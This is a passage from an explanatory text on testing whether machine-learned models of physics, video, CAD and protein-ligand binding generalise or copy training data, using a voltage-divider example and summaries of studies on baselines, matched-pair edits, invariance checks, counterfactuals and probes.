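| 14 kΩ | 6 kΩ | 3 V | 6 V | 1 V (from 9 kΩ and 1 kΩ) |
| 12 kΩ | 8 kΩ | 4 V | 8 V | 3 V (from 7 kΩ and 3 kΩ) |
| 10 kΩ | 10 kΩ | 5 V | 10 V | 5 V (from 5 kΩ and 5 kΩ) |

In the last row, copying gives the right answer, so the tester can't use that divider to distinguish a model that copies from one that has learned the law. The baseline also depends on the measure of nearness, which here is the straight-line distance between pairs of resistances. If only R2 counted, the nearest record to the second divider would be the one with 2 kΩ and 8 kΩ, and copying it would give 8 V, the same answer as the shortcut.

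The tester can also calculate where a prediction falls between the two rules:

s = (model − law) / (shortcut − law)

A model that follows the law scores 0, and one that follows the shortcut scores 1. For the 12 kΩ and 8 kΩ divider, a prediction of 7.8 V scores 0.95. A prediction of 1 V scores −0.75, which fits neither rule and suggests some other problem.

Comparing the model with an oracle, a program that has the correct equations, matters most when the measurements are noisy. Even the oracle then has some error, and a model whose error is equally low has done as well as the test can show.

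### Video models of moving balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind on video generators in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used diffusion models, which refine a whole clip from noise instead of predicting one token after another, but the logic of the test is the same. They trained the models from scratch because nobody could say which physics videos an existing model had been trained on.

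A simulator produced videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell under gravity. In training, the radii ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 and the speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The unfamiliar cases used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both. The model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then located each ball in the generated frames and calculated its speed.

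This software had an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos, and this served as the oracle score. For constant-speed motion, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 on familiar cases and 0.427 on unfamiliar ones. More training data didn't reliably reduce the error on unfamiliar cases. A smaller model's error on them was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

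Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example. After training only on speeds of 2.5 to 4, a model made slower balls speed up. When the training videos also included mirror images, slow balls sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. In another experiment, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Changing a ball's colour alters far more pixels than turning it into a square, which may be why the model matched examples by colour before shape.

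These experiments are better evidence of copying than the average error of 0.427, because the main comparison had no nearest-neighbour baseline. If the test speeds were evenly spread, always reusing the closest training speed would give an average error of 0.6 on the slow balls and 1.25 on the fast ones, but almost none on balls that were unfamiliar only in radius. An average over all three groups doesn't show whether the model did better than this baseline.

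The models handled unfamiliar values well when those values were surrounded by training data. Kang and colleagues removed patches of speed combinations from the collision data, and the error inside those patches stayed close to the error on familiar cases, but it was large outside the trained region. For constant-speed motion, a narrow gap in the training speeds did little harm, but with a wide gap the generated speeds shifted towards the edges of the gap. A model may therefore succeed inside the training range just by interpolating between neighbouring examples.

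New combinations were also easier for the model than values outside the training range. In a separate simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing and asked ten people to judge whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
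|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of combinations. But each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data also grew tenfold, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different architecture that did much better on the same simulator. The model converts each frame into coordinates and calculates their speed and acceleration from three frames. A learned network predicts only the change in acceleration, and the model then calculates the next position using fixed arithmetic. Averaged over five tasks, its position error rose from 0.044 on familiar cases to 0.057 on unfamiliar ones. For a video diffusion model like the ones Kang and colleagues used, the error rose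 from 0.069 to 0.369.

Part of this success comes from the built-in arithmetic, which continues a constant speed or a constant acceleration even if the network adds nothing, so the model needs to learn little to pass those tasks. Collisions are more informative because the arithmetic doesn't determine how balls rebound. After the impact, the new model's error rose from 0.063 to 0.104 and the diffusion model's from 0.070 to 0.333. Without the built-in arithmetic, the new model did worse than the diffusion model, with errors of 0.176 and 0.521. *Render, Don't Decode* (2026) reports that another model also handles unfamiliar radii and speeds, but the evidence is four sequences that look right.

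*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tested a fine-tuned video model on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. The model's acceleration error nearly doubled, to 6.15. That figure combines the new ranges of height, speed and slope with the change in friction, so it doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

### Structures under unfamiliar loads

In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure deforms as little as possible under a load. Conventional software repeatedly simulates and adjusts a layout, while generative models try to produce the finished layout directly. Their usual score is compliance error, which is how much more the generated structure deforms than the conventional design.

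The model in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) used too much material when the researchers asked for a structure that filled less than 30% of the available space, which was below its training range. The share it filled stayed near the lowest it had seen in training. It coped better with a load in the middle of the space, although every training load was on the edge. The paper shows only one structure for the second result, so more cases are needed to confirm the difference between the two kinds of shift.

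One response is to train on data so broad that few requests are unfamiliar. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) assembled 2.2 million optimised structures with random loads, supports, shapes and resolutions.

*OAT3D* (2026) describes a model that generates three-dimensional structures. The model's average compliance error was 23.84% on a few textbook problems, such as a bridge and a cantilever beam. Its median error was 0.89% on 2,000 problems from NITO-3D. The model had never trained on this dataset, which places loads and supports differently.

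Those two figures aren't comparable, because one is an average and the other a median, and the NITO-3D designs had also gone through five rounds of further optimisation. Those rounds use physics to improve a design, so a fair test of the model would include a control that runs the same five rounds starting from a plain block of material.

In *TopoMamba*, Lou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier models generalise poorly because they don't capture how force travels from the load to the supports. They built the relation between loads and supports into their model and coupled it to a conventional optimiser, so some of the physics came from the developers, as with the ball videos. They reported better results on unfamiliar cases.

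### CAD models on another collection

In *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on DeepCAD to turn engineering drawings into CAD programs. Its overlap with the correct solid was 0.79 on DeepCAD parts, about 0.37 on Fusion 360 parts and 0.35 on Zero-to-CAD parts. Checking only whether the programs ran would have missed this drop, because 95% to 96% of them still did. Zero-to-CAD parts use operations that DeepCAD lacks, which may explain some of the errors there. Fusion 360 parts use the same two operations as DeepCAD parts, sketching an outline and extruding it, so the drop there must have another cause, possibly more difficult shapes.

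Validity can improve on a new dataset even as accuracy falls. *Mamba-CAD* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trained models to compress a sequence of CAD commands and then reconstruct it. The training sequences had up to 128 commands, while those in the new dataset, Fusion 360, had at most 60.

| Model | Invalid, own test set | Invalid, Fusion 360 | Shape error, own test set | Shape error, Fusion 360 |
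|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD's model | 14.83% | 10.78% | 2.97 | 10.97 |
| Mamba-CAD | 5.41% | 3.72% | 0.64 | 1.31 |

The shape error is a median distance between the surfaces of the two solids, multiplied by 1,000. Both models produced fewer invalid parts on the new collection, probably because there are fewer places to make a mistake in a shorter sequence. But the shape error was about twice as large for Mamba-CAD and almost four times as large for DeepCAD's model.

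Leaving out whole families gives more control than changing datasets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced *BenchCAD*, a collection of 17,900 programs for 106 families of industrial parts, such as gears and springs. They trained one model on all the families, one with ten families removed, and one without any of the new collection. The first shows what is achievable when the families are familiar, and the third shows how much the other training data contributes. If the second model scores no better than the third on the missing families, training on the remaining 96 did not help with them. They report that training helped on familiar families but that generalisation to the missing ones remained limited.

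They also tested models on black images instead of views of the part. Any score above zero on those images must come from guessing what parts usually look like, so it serves as a baseline for the test with actual views.

### Proteins and drug molecules

Some of the most careful measurements of similarity to training data come from biology. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, jointly predict the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, or ligand, that binds to it.

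*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. New structures often resemble old ones, so splitting by date doesn't ensure that the test cases are unlike the training data. The study scored each test case by multiplying how much of its pocket matched a training structure by how well the two ligands overlapped in position, shape and chemistry. For example, a 90% pocket match and a 50% ligand overlap give a score of 45 out of 100. About three quarters of the ligands scored above 50. A common filter, which excludes proteins that share more than 40% of their sequence with a training protein, missed many close matches because proteins with quite different sequences can have nearly the same pocket.

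All four models were more accurate on cases that resembled their training data. A baseline that copied the ligand's position from the most similar training structure came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy on the most familiar cases. A second baseline, a physics-based docking program, searched for positions where the ligand fits. Given the true shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the unfamiliar cases were not harder in themselves, which could otherwise have explained the models' drop in accuracy.

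Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, got a result that seems to conflict with this. They found no meaningful correlation between AlphaFold3's accuracy and how closely a ligand resembled the ones in its training data. They used 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a coronavirus protein, after excluding 62 that weren't clear enough. AlphaFold3 and another model, Chai-1, placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the measured position, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program.

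Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues also compared the pockets and the ligands' positions, and found that chemically different ligands can sit in almost the same way. All the Mac1 ligands bind in one pocket, and up to 326 of the same laboratory's Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoff. The Mac1 test is therefore good evidence that the models can place new molecules in a well-studied pocket, but it provides little evidence of how they perform on new pockets.

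The models did much worse when the pocket itself changed shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of the protein had swung open, and AlphaFold3 predicted none of these openings. It correctly predicted a smaller twist in 4 of the 19 structures that had it, and wrongly predicted it in 8 that didn't. Kim and colleagues say this supports the view that the models learn particular patterns of interaction more than the underlying physics.

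Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz on GPCRs, a large class of receptors in cell membranes. The 253 test structures came from families left out of its training data. Its top prediction was within 2.5 ångströms in 37% of cases. Boltz-2 did better on average, but its training data included 73 of the structures, and most of the improvement was on those. On the other 180, the difference was not statistically significant, so comparing only the averages would have made Boltz-2 look better at generalising.

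### Misleading passes and failures

A model can pass an out-of-distribution test because the shortcut still works there. If the tester raises the divider's supply to 20 V but leaves the resistances at 6 kΩ and 4 kΩ, the input is unlike anything in the archive, yet the law and the shortcut both give 8 V. A correct answer rules out a model that merely recalls 4 V for those resistors, but not one that uses the shortcut. The tester should work out in advance what each rival rule predicts and keep the cases where the predictions differ by more than the measurement error. A pass on those cases still rules out only the rival rules that the tester considered.

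A model can fail even if it has learned the right relation, because the input may not contain the answer or the notation may be too coarse to express it. In some of the videos that Kang and colleagues generated, whether a ball fit through a gap depended on a difference of about one pixel, too little for the model to judge from the image. Mamba-CAD scales every part to fit the same cube and rounds each dimension to one of 256 levels. On a part 256 mm long, the levels are about 1 mm apart, so the model couldn't represent a clearance of 0.2 mm even if it had learned why the part needs one.

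A tester can check a model's encoding separately from its predictions. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator that compresses a video before predicting it. Compressing and restoring videos of unfamiliar balls gave an error of 0.011, while the full model's predictions had an error of 0.908, so the compression had kept the information and the fault lay in the prediction.

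Lack of coverage is harder to rule out, and it affects the 20 kΩ test too. Any two resistances that add up to 20 kΩ include at least one of 10 kΩ or more, and no resistor in the archive is that large. If every value has its own token, training never adjusted the token for 12 kΩ. Even a model that applied the law perfectly to familiar values would have no information about what that token means, just as the planetary-orbit model starts with no information about which bins are adjacent. Its errors would probably be scattered, whereas a model using the shortcut would be wrong by a factor of two each time.

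A new combination of familiar values avoids the problem. For 2 kΩ and 3 kΩ on a 10 V supply, the law gives 6 V and the shortcut gives 3 V. The archive contains both resistances and both voltages.

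## Changing one cause and checking what follows

The divider with 2 kΩ and 3 kΩ tests a model on a complete new case. A matched-pair test instead changes one element of a design the model already handles and compares the change in the model's prediction with the change that would actually occur. Because everything else stays the same, the result shows which quantities the model's answer depends on.

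### Matched pairs

Let x be a design and x′ the same design with one element changed. A simulator f gives the true effect, and the model m gives the predicted one:

Δ = f(x′) − f(x)

Δ̂ = m(x′) − m(x)

The archived divider with 6 kΩ and 4 kΩ outputs 4 V. The table compares the law with the two shortcuts that fit the archive. One uses only R2 (Vout = Vin · R2 / 10 kΩ), and the other uses only R1 (Vout = Vin · (1 − R1/10 kΩ)). Every resistance in the table occurs in the archive.

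| Edit | Law | R2 shortcut | R1 shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 from 6 kΩ to 1 kΩ | +4 V | 0 | +5 V |
| R2 from 4 kΩ to 9 kΩ | +2 V | +5 V | 0 |

Each shortcut ignores one resistor, and a single edit to that resistor reveals it.

The simplest score is the share of pairs for which Δ̂ and Δ have the same sign, leaving out pairs whose true effect is too small to measure. For the size of the change, a tester can use

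S = 1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts no change scores 0. Over the two edits in the table, the R2 shortcut scores −0.25 and the R1 shortcut scores 0.75. The R1 shortcut's score is fairly high even though it ignores R2 and scores 0 on edits to R2 alone, so the tester should calculate S separately for each element.

Location matters when a design has several outputs. Let A be the set of outputs that really change by more than a chosen threshold, and Â the set that changes in the model's prediction. Their overlap is

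J = |A ∩ Â| / |A ∪ Â|

Suppose two voltage dividers share an ideal supply, and designers have always made them identical. Changing a resistor in the first should affect only the first output. A model that has learned that the two outputs match will change both, so J will be one half.

With simulated motion, the timing of a response matters as well as its sign. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) fitted a model of a simulated two-legged robot's dynamics to the internal representation of a video generator. They report that the fitted model predicted the sign and timing of responses to control changes held out of training.

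Some generators, such as *ARCS*, produce a design from a specification. To test them, the tester edits the specification, simulates the designs generated before and after the edit, and compares the change in performance with the change requested.

These scores measure only changes. A model whose voltages are all 0.3 V too high still gets every difference right, so a matched-pair test needs an ordinary accuracy test alongside it.

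### Edits that should change nothing

Let g be an edit that leaves the circuit unchanged, such as renaming a resistor or reordering the lines of a netlist. The invariance error is

E = average of |m(g(x)) − m(x)|

over many designs and edits, and it should be 0. When the model gives a probability for every possible token t, the tester can compare all the probabilities at once:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(t | g(x)) − P(t | x)|

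The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a model gives 4 V a probability of 80% and 6 V a probability of 20%, and renaming R1 changes these to 60% and 40%, TV is 0.2.

Multiplying both resistances by the same factor also leaves the output of the unloaded divider unchanged. With a factor of 1.5, the resistances become 9 kΩ and 6 kΩ and the output stays at 4 V, whereas the R2 shortcut gives 6 V and the R1 shortcut gives 1 V. This edit changes two elements, but it is useful when no simulator is available because the correct output is always the original one.

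A model that always answers 4 V passes every invariance test, and one that changes its answer at random after every edit gets the sign of the change right about half the time. The tester therefore has to run both kinds of test on the same model.

The tester also needs to know how much the output varies when nothing in the design has changed. In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, Xiao (2026) ran the same CAD prompts through a model in batches of 8 and batches of 32, always taking the most likely token. The outputs matched exactly in only 78% of cases, apparently because of padding, the filler that software adds to make all the prompts in a batch the same length. The effect on scores was small, but a tester who counted any difference in the text as a failure would have blamed the model for these mismatches.

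### From an intervention to a counterfactual

A matched-pair test with a simulator usually involves an intervention, such as setting R1 to 12 kΩ. The answer to a counterfactual question can also depend on earlier observations of the particular circuit.

Suppose a technician measures a voltage divider with a 10 V input, R1 = 6 kΩ and R2 = 4 kΩ, and reads 3.6 V instead of 4 V. What would the reading on the same circuit have been if R1 had been 12 kΩ? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps.

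First, use the evidence to work out what is hidden. The current through R1 is (10 − 3.6)/6 kΩ, or 1.067 mA, but only 3.6/4 kΩ, or 0.9 mA, passes through R2. The missing 0.167 mA must leave through something else connected to the output. If that is a resistor to ground, its resistance is

3.6 V / 0.167 mA = 21.6 kΩ

Second, make the change. R1 becomes 12 kΩ, and R2 and the hidden load stay as they were.

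Third, calculate the result. R2 and the load together act as a single resistance of 4 · 21.6/(4 + 21.6) = 3.375 kΩ, so

Vout = 10 · 3.375/(12 + 3.375) ≈ 2.2 V

An unloaded divider would have read 2.5 V. If half of a firm's dividers had this load and half had none, changing R1 to 12 kΩ in a randomly chosen one would give 2.35 V on average. That average is correct for the firm's dividers as a group but wrong for the one on the technician's bench.

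The first step depends on an assumption about the mechanism, because several faults could produce the same reading:

| Explanation for the 3.6 V | Output had R1 been 12 kΩ |
|---|---|
| A 21.6 kΩ resistor across the output | 2.2 V |
| A device that always draws 0.167 mA from the output | 2.0 V |
| A supply that has dropped to 9 V | 2.25 V |
| An R1 that was really 7.1 kΩ | 2.5 V |

Measuring the supply would rule out the third explanation, and measuring R1 would rule out the fourth. The test is fair only if the model's input contains enough information to choose among the explanations.

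To test a sequence model, an examiner could supply the circuit and its 3.6 V reading, then ask for the output with the new R1. An answer near 2.5 V means that the model ignored the reading. An answer near 2.2 V is encouraging, but the model could have used a cruder rule that lowers the new output by the same 10% as the old one, giving 2.25 V. A heavier load makes the two methods easier to tell apart. If the original circuit reads 2 V, the load is 2.4 kΩ, and the three steps give 1.11 V while the proportional rule gives 1.25 V.

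### Measured changes in proteins

Protein databases contain matched pairs of measured structures, one of a protein and one of the same protein with a single amino acid replaced. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, collected 6,967 such pairs and compared the measured structural changes with AlphaFold3's predictions.

Two measurements of the same unaltered protein also differ slightly. To allow for this, they required at least five structures of each original protein. For each amino acid i, they calculated how much its distances to its neighbours differ between two structures, and then took the ratio

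D̃ᵢ = (average difference between mutant and original) / (average difference between copies of the original)

A ratio of 1 means that the mutation made no more difference than repeating the measurement would. Many mutations had a ratio of about 1 even at the altered site. On average, the ratio was highest there and levelled off 12 to 15 ångströms away.

At the altered site, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and measured ratios was about 0.55. It fell to about 0.35 far from the site, and to about 0.2 at the site when they looked only at mutations that caused large changes. Correlations often shrink when a test covers a narrower range of cases, but that doesn't seem to explain the fall to 0.2. The correlation between the structural change and the change in how much of the site is exposed to water was about 0.6, and it didn't weaken for large changes. (Nobody can use exposure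 to make the prediction, though, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure.)

The 0.55 may be too high because both ratios have the same denominator, which creates some correlation automatically. But it could be too low because Liu and colleagues compared AlphaFold3's prediction for the mutant with the measured original instead of its prediction for the original, so any error unrelated to the mutation counts as a predicted change. The ratio also has no sign, so it can't show whether the model moved an amino acid in the right direction.

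### Binding sites that should no longer bind

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made much larger changes, whose effects a chemist could predict. They tested the co-folding models AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They picked the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP and replaced them in three ways. The first version replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the contacts that hold the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one as different as possible in volume and polarity, such as a small polar one with a large non-polar one.

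They also altered ligands. They added methyl groups to glucose. These groups take up space and prevent the hydrogen bonds that hold glucose in its enzyme. In ATP, they replaced the negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

The true effects came from funnel metadynamics, a physics simulation that repeatedly pushes a ligand in and out of its pocket and estimates how much of the time it would stay inside.

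| Change | Simulated chance of staying bound | Where the models put the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 0.61 | In the pocket (all four) |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 0.42 | In the pocket (all four) |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Fully in the pocket (Chai-1, RoseTTAFold); shifted but still drawn to it (the others) |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the pocket (all four) |
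| One methyl group on glucose | 0.81 | Out of the pocket (Chai-1); hardly moved (the others) |
| Three or more methyl groups on glucose | 0.00 | Out (Chai-1); gradually moving out (AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold); slowest to move (Boltz-1) |
| Three positive groups on ATP | 0.00 | Partly out (AlphaFold3, Boltz-1); hardly moved (the others) |

The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are the strongest evidence against the models, because several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is impossible whether or not the ligand binds. The glycine version is much weaker evidence, because in the simulation ATP still stayed bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% before the change. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with the expected response because it moved the glucose out as soon as the first methyl group was added. But in their simulation the glucose was still bound 81% of the time at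 that point, so the three models that hardly moved it were closer to the truth.

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the three pocket changes on a complex they say was not in that data, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again placed the ligand in nearly the same position every time, while RoseTTAFold got even the unaltered complex wrong.

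They also ran AlphaFold3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs from a standard collection. For the original proteins, 78% of its high-confidence predictions put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position. After the pocket changes, 42% to 52% still put the ligand within 2 ångströms of where it had been in the original.

### Did the models get the altered protein?

Most co-folding models receive the protein's own sequence along with the aligned sequences, and sometimes the structures, of related proteins found by a software search. Masters and colleagues point out that changing 11 amino acids probably leaves the search results unchanged. Much of the model's input would then still describe a protein with a working pocket, so the edit changed less of the input than it appears to.

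*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compared AlphaFold3 with ESMFold, which doesn't use related sequences. The researchers replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins with ones likely to disrupt the structure, then compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the original protein. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold3's predictions for single-chain proteins still had the same overall fold on average. ESMFold's predictions changed much more between 20% and 40% replacement.

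ESMFold's greater response fits the idea that related sequences keep AlphaFold3's prediction from changing, but the two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. AlphaFold3 was just as unresponsive on proteins with no close relative in its training data. That is hard to explain by memory of particular proteins and easier to explain by reliance on the related sequences it looks up. ESMFold's predictions aren't necessarily more accurate, since nobody measured the mutated proteins. For 15 other proteins, laboratory experiments had shown that changes in certain regions make the protein switch to a different fold. When Feldman and colleagues altered those regions, AlphaFold3's predictions showed little sign of a switch. A cleaner test of whether the related sequences are the cause would run one model with and without them, on both the original and the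 altered protein.

A different objection is that co-folding models predict where a ligand would bind, given that it does. Lu and Huang (2026) note in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* that developers often train structure predictors only on molecules that do bind, so a confidence score is conditional on the interaction being real. The old pocket may therefore be a reasonable prediction even for a weak binder. This helps explain the high confidence scores, but the overlapping atoms are still errors.

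### Boltz-2 with a second ligand

Hasyim (November 2026) examined Boltz-2 in more detail in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* A co-folding model can produce a different structure each time it runs. Hasyim used a Monte Carlo method to estimate how often Boltz-2 would produce each structure, including those far too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

One matched pair of tests used the enzyme p38α, which has two pockets that can each hold a compound called 4-FPP. With 4-FPP alone, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second drug that binds in the main pocket, the drug occupied that pocket and 4-FPP moved to the other one 99.99% of the time. The direction and location of the change were both correct. However, the training data included each arrangement, as well as a structure with 4-FPP and a closely related drug together, so the model may have reproduced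 a memorized answer. The response was also incomplete, because part of the protein around the second pocket shifts by 1.5 to 2.5 ångströms in measured structures but moved only about 0.2 ångströms in the model.

Recall can't explain Boltz-2's results for EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that changes shape depending on which small molecule it holds. With a stand-in for GTP attached, Boltz-2 gave a loop near the binding site the correct shape 99.95% of the time, compared with 0.15% when nothing was attached. With GDP attached, the whole protein should swing open, but Boltz-2 put it near the open position only 0.0009% of the time. The open structure was in its training data, and a force-field calculation found no significant energy penalty for opening. Boltz-2 could therefore generate the open shape but didn't link it to GDP.

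Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and also memorised training data. The evidence for physics is that Boltz-2 produced a half-open form of EF-Tu that matches nothing in the training data. One force field has an energy minimum exactly at that form, though a second doesn't. Hasyim also tested three complexes released after the training data ended. In one, Boltz-2 found the right position for a ligand quite unlike its training examples. In another, every position it produced was at least 20 ångströms off and resembled the training data much more than the true position did.

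Hasyim also notes that the MEK1 structure used by Masters and colleagues predates Boltz-2's training cutoff. It was a fair test of how the older models handle an unfamiliar structure, but it is not one for Boltz-2.

### A CAD program with the wrong header

The CAD experiment by Xiao changes a stated intention instead of a physical part. It started with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, and trained it further on 10,000 CAD programs from DeepCAD. Each program began with a header like this one:

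```
# design intent: circle thin
```

A script wrote the headers by searching the program text for five features: a circle, a polygon with at least five sides, a thin part (depth less than 0.3 times the width), a tall part (depth more than twice the width), and more than one extrusion. A second version of the model used special tokens for the features instead of words.

In the test, the model received the first 40% of a program it had not seen and wrote the rest. The header was correct, taken from another program, or missing. Xiao trained a baseline model on the same programs without headers.

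A separate checker then ran each finished program and inspected the solid. It shared no code with the script that wrote the headers. The score, called adherence, is

adherence = (intended features present in the solid) / (intended features)

and a program that doesn't run scores 0. The checker left out the multiple-extrusion feature, because overlapping extrusions merge into one solid.

When the script that wrote the headers also scored adherence, a correct text header seemed to raise it by 0.226 over the baseline. An independent check on the solids found a gain of 0.117. Nearly all of the difference came from programs that contained the right text but didn't run.

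The 400 test programs gave only 298 distinct inputs, because programs for many simple parts begin the same way. One opening was shared by 41 programs. Xiao therefore based the main conclusions on the 298 distinct inputs, but the table covers all 400 programs and shows averages over three training runs with text headers. The control is another model trained on shuffled headers.

| Model and header | Programs that ran | Adherence, all | Adherence, those that ran |
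|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, never had headers | 60.3% | 0.406 | 0.673 |
| Standard, correct header | 62.6% | 0.523 | 0.836 |
| Standard, wrong header | 63.8% | 0.325 | 0.510 |
| Standard, header missing | 85.5% | 0.243 | 0.28 |
| Control, correct header | 54.6% | 0.343 | 0.628 |
| Control, wrong header | 54.8% | 0.340 | 0.621 |

Given a wrong header, the standard model did worse than the baseline. The gap was 0.058 over the 298 distinct inputs (95% interval 0.026 to 0.089), and 0.115 when the header used special tokens instead of words. Programs generated with a wrong text header ran slightly more often than the baseline's, so crashes don't explain the worse performance.

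Leaving the header out was even worse. Most of the programs ran, but 59% of those that ran produced none of the scored features. In the paper's title, "worse than never conditioning" therefore means worse than a model that never had headers, not worse than the same model with the header left out.

### The control for unfamiliar inputs

A model trained only on correct headers has never seen a header that contradicts the program below it. The wrong header might have done damage just by being strange, whatever it said. This is the main objection to any test that alters an input, and it is most serious when the output gets worse. (It has less force against the pocket changes in CDK2, where the trouble was that the output stayed the same.)

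To answer this, Xiao trained the control model on the same programs and headers, but gave each program a header from another program. About 9% of the headers were still right by chance. Mismatched headers were normal for this model, and it had almost no opportunity to learn how the words relate to the shape. At test time, it received exactly the same wrong headers as the standard model.

Among programs that ran, replacing a correct header with a wrong one lowered adherence by 0.326 for the standard model and by 0.007 for the control. These averages cover somewhat different programs, since a header can affect which ones run. Among programs that ran in all four conditions, adherence still fell by 0.274 more for the standard model than for the control, and the standard model's drop was significantly larger in each of the three training runs.

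The standard model's output also shifted towards the wrong header. For features that the real part lacked, Xiao compared how often they appeared when they were in the header and when they weren't. Among programs that ran, including "thin" in the header raised the rate of thin parts by 62 percentage points. The increase was 49 points for polygons and 41 for tall parts, but only 2 for circles, which the first 40% of the program had often already determined. For the control, no feature changed by more than about 5 points, and no change was statistically significant.

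The control was a weaker model than planned, and in one of its three training runs it fell below the minimum adherence Xiao had set in advance. A weaker model's score has less room to fall, but the control scored 0.628 among programs that ran, close to the baseline's 0.673, which still left plenty of room. The experiment also can't show that misreading the header put the standard model below the baseline, because the control was below the baseline by about the same amount with either header.

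Xiao also notes that the standard model may detect a clash between the header and the opening lines and then do worse. A further experiment to test this was inconclusive. But a clash alone would not easily explain why the output shifts towards the features named in the header, such as a thin part when the header includes "thin".

The experiment therefore shows that the model learned a link from header to geometry, but not that it knows any physics. "Thin" here is a ratio of two dimensions, and nothing in the training or scoring involved loads, strength or what the part is for. The intervention establishes what causes the model's output, not what causes anything in a mechanical part. Even the direction of cause is reversed, since the header affects the geometry the model generates, whereas in the data a script derived each header from a finished program.

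A developer could build the same control for the voltage dividers by shuffling the output voltages among the archived records and retraining. The retrained model can do no better than predict the archive's usual spread of voltages whatever the resistances are, so changing R1 should hardly affect its answer. If lowering R1 from 6 kΩ to 1 kΩ raises the original model's prediction by 5 V but hardly changes the control's, the original model has learned a relation between resistance and voltage. That relation is still wrong, because the simulator gives a rise of 4 V, while the R1 shortcut predicts 5 V.

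## Whether the model contains a physical quantity, and whether it uses it

Changing a resistor in the input shows whether a model's answer depends on that resistor, but not how the model computes the answer from it. A tester with access to the network can look inside it for intermediate quantities, such as the divider's total resistance, and change them directly.

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. A linear probe tries to calculate a physical quantity from that list:

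ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, ŷ is the estimate, and w and b are numbers that the tester fits on one set of cases. The usual score, calculated on other cases, is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ is its average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an R² of 0.

A high R² shows that simple arithmetic can extract the quantity from the activations, but not that the model ever does so. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model trained on the divider archive computes R1 + R2. That total never varies in the archive, so the tester has to fit the probe on other dividers. If one probe reads R1 and another reads R2, adding their weights gives a probe that reads the total. A model could therefore score an R² of 1 for R1 + R2 while following the shortcut and never adding the two.

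Any accurate predictor may well get high probe scores. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) considers a model that predicts the next state by adding a displacement to the current one. If the model is accurate, its activations must contain something close to that displacement, so a linear probe for the change in a physical quantity should work fairly well. The probe gets worse as the model's errors grow, or if the quantity is a strongly non-linear function of the state.

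### The board inside an Othello model

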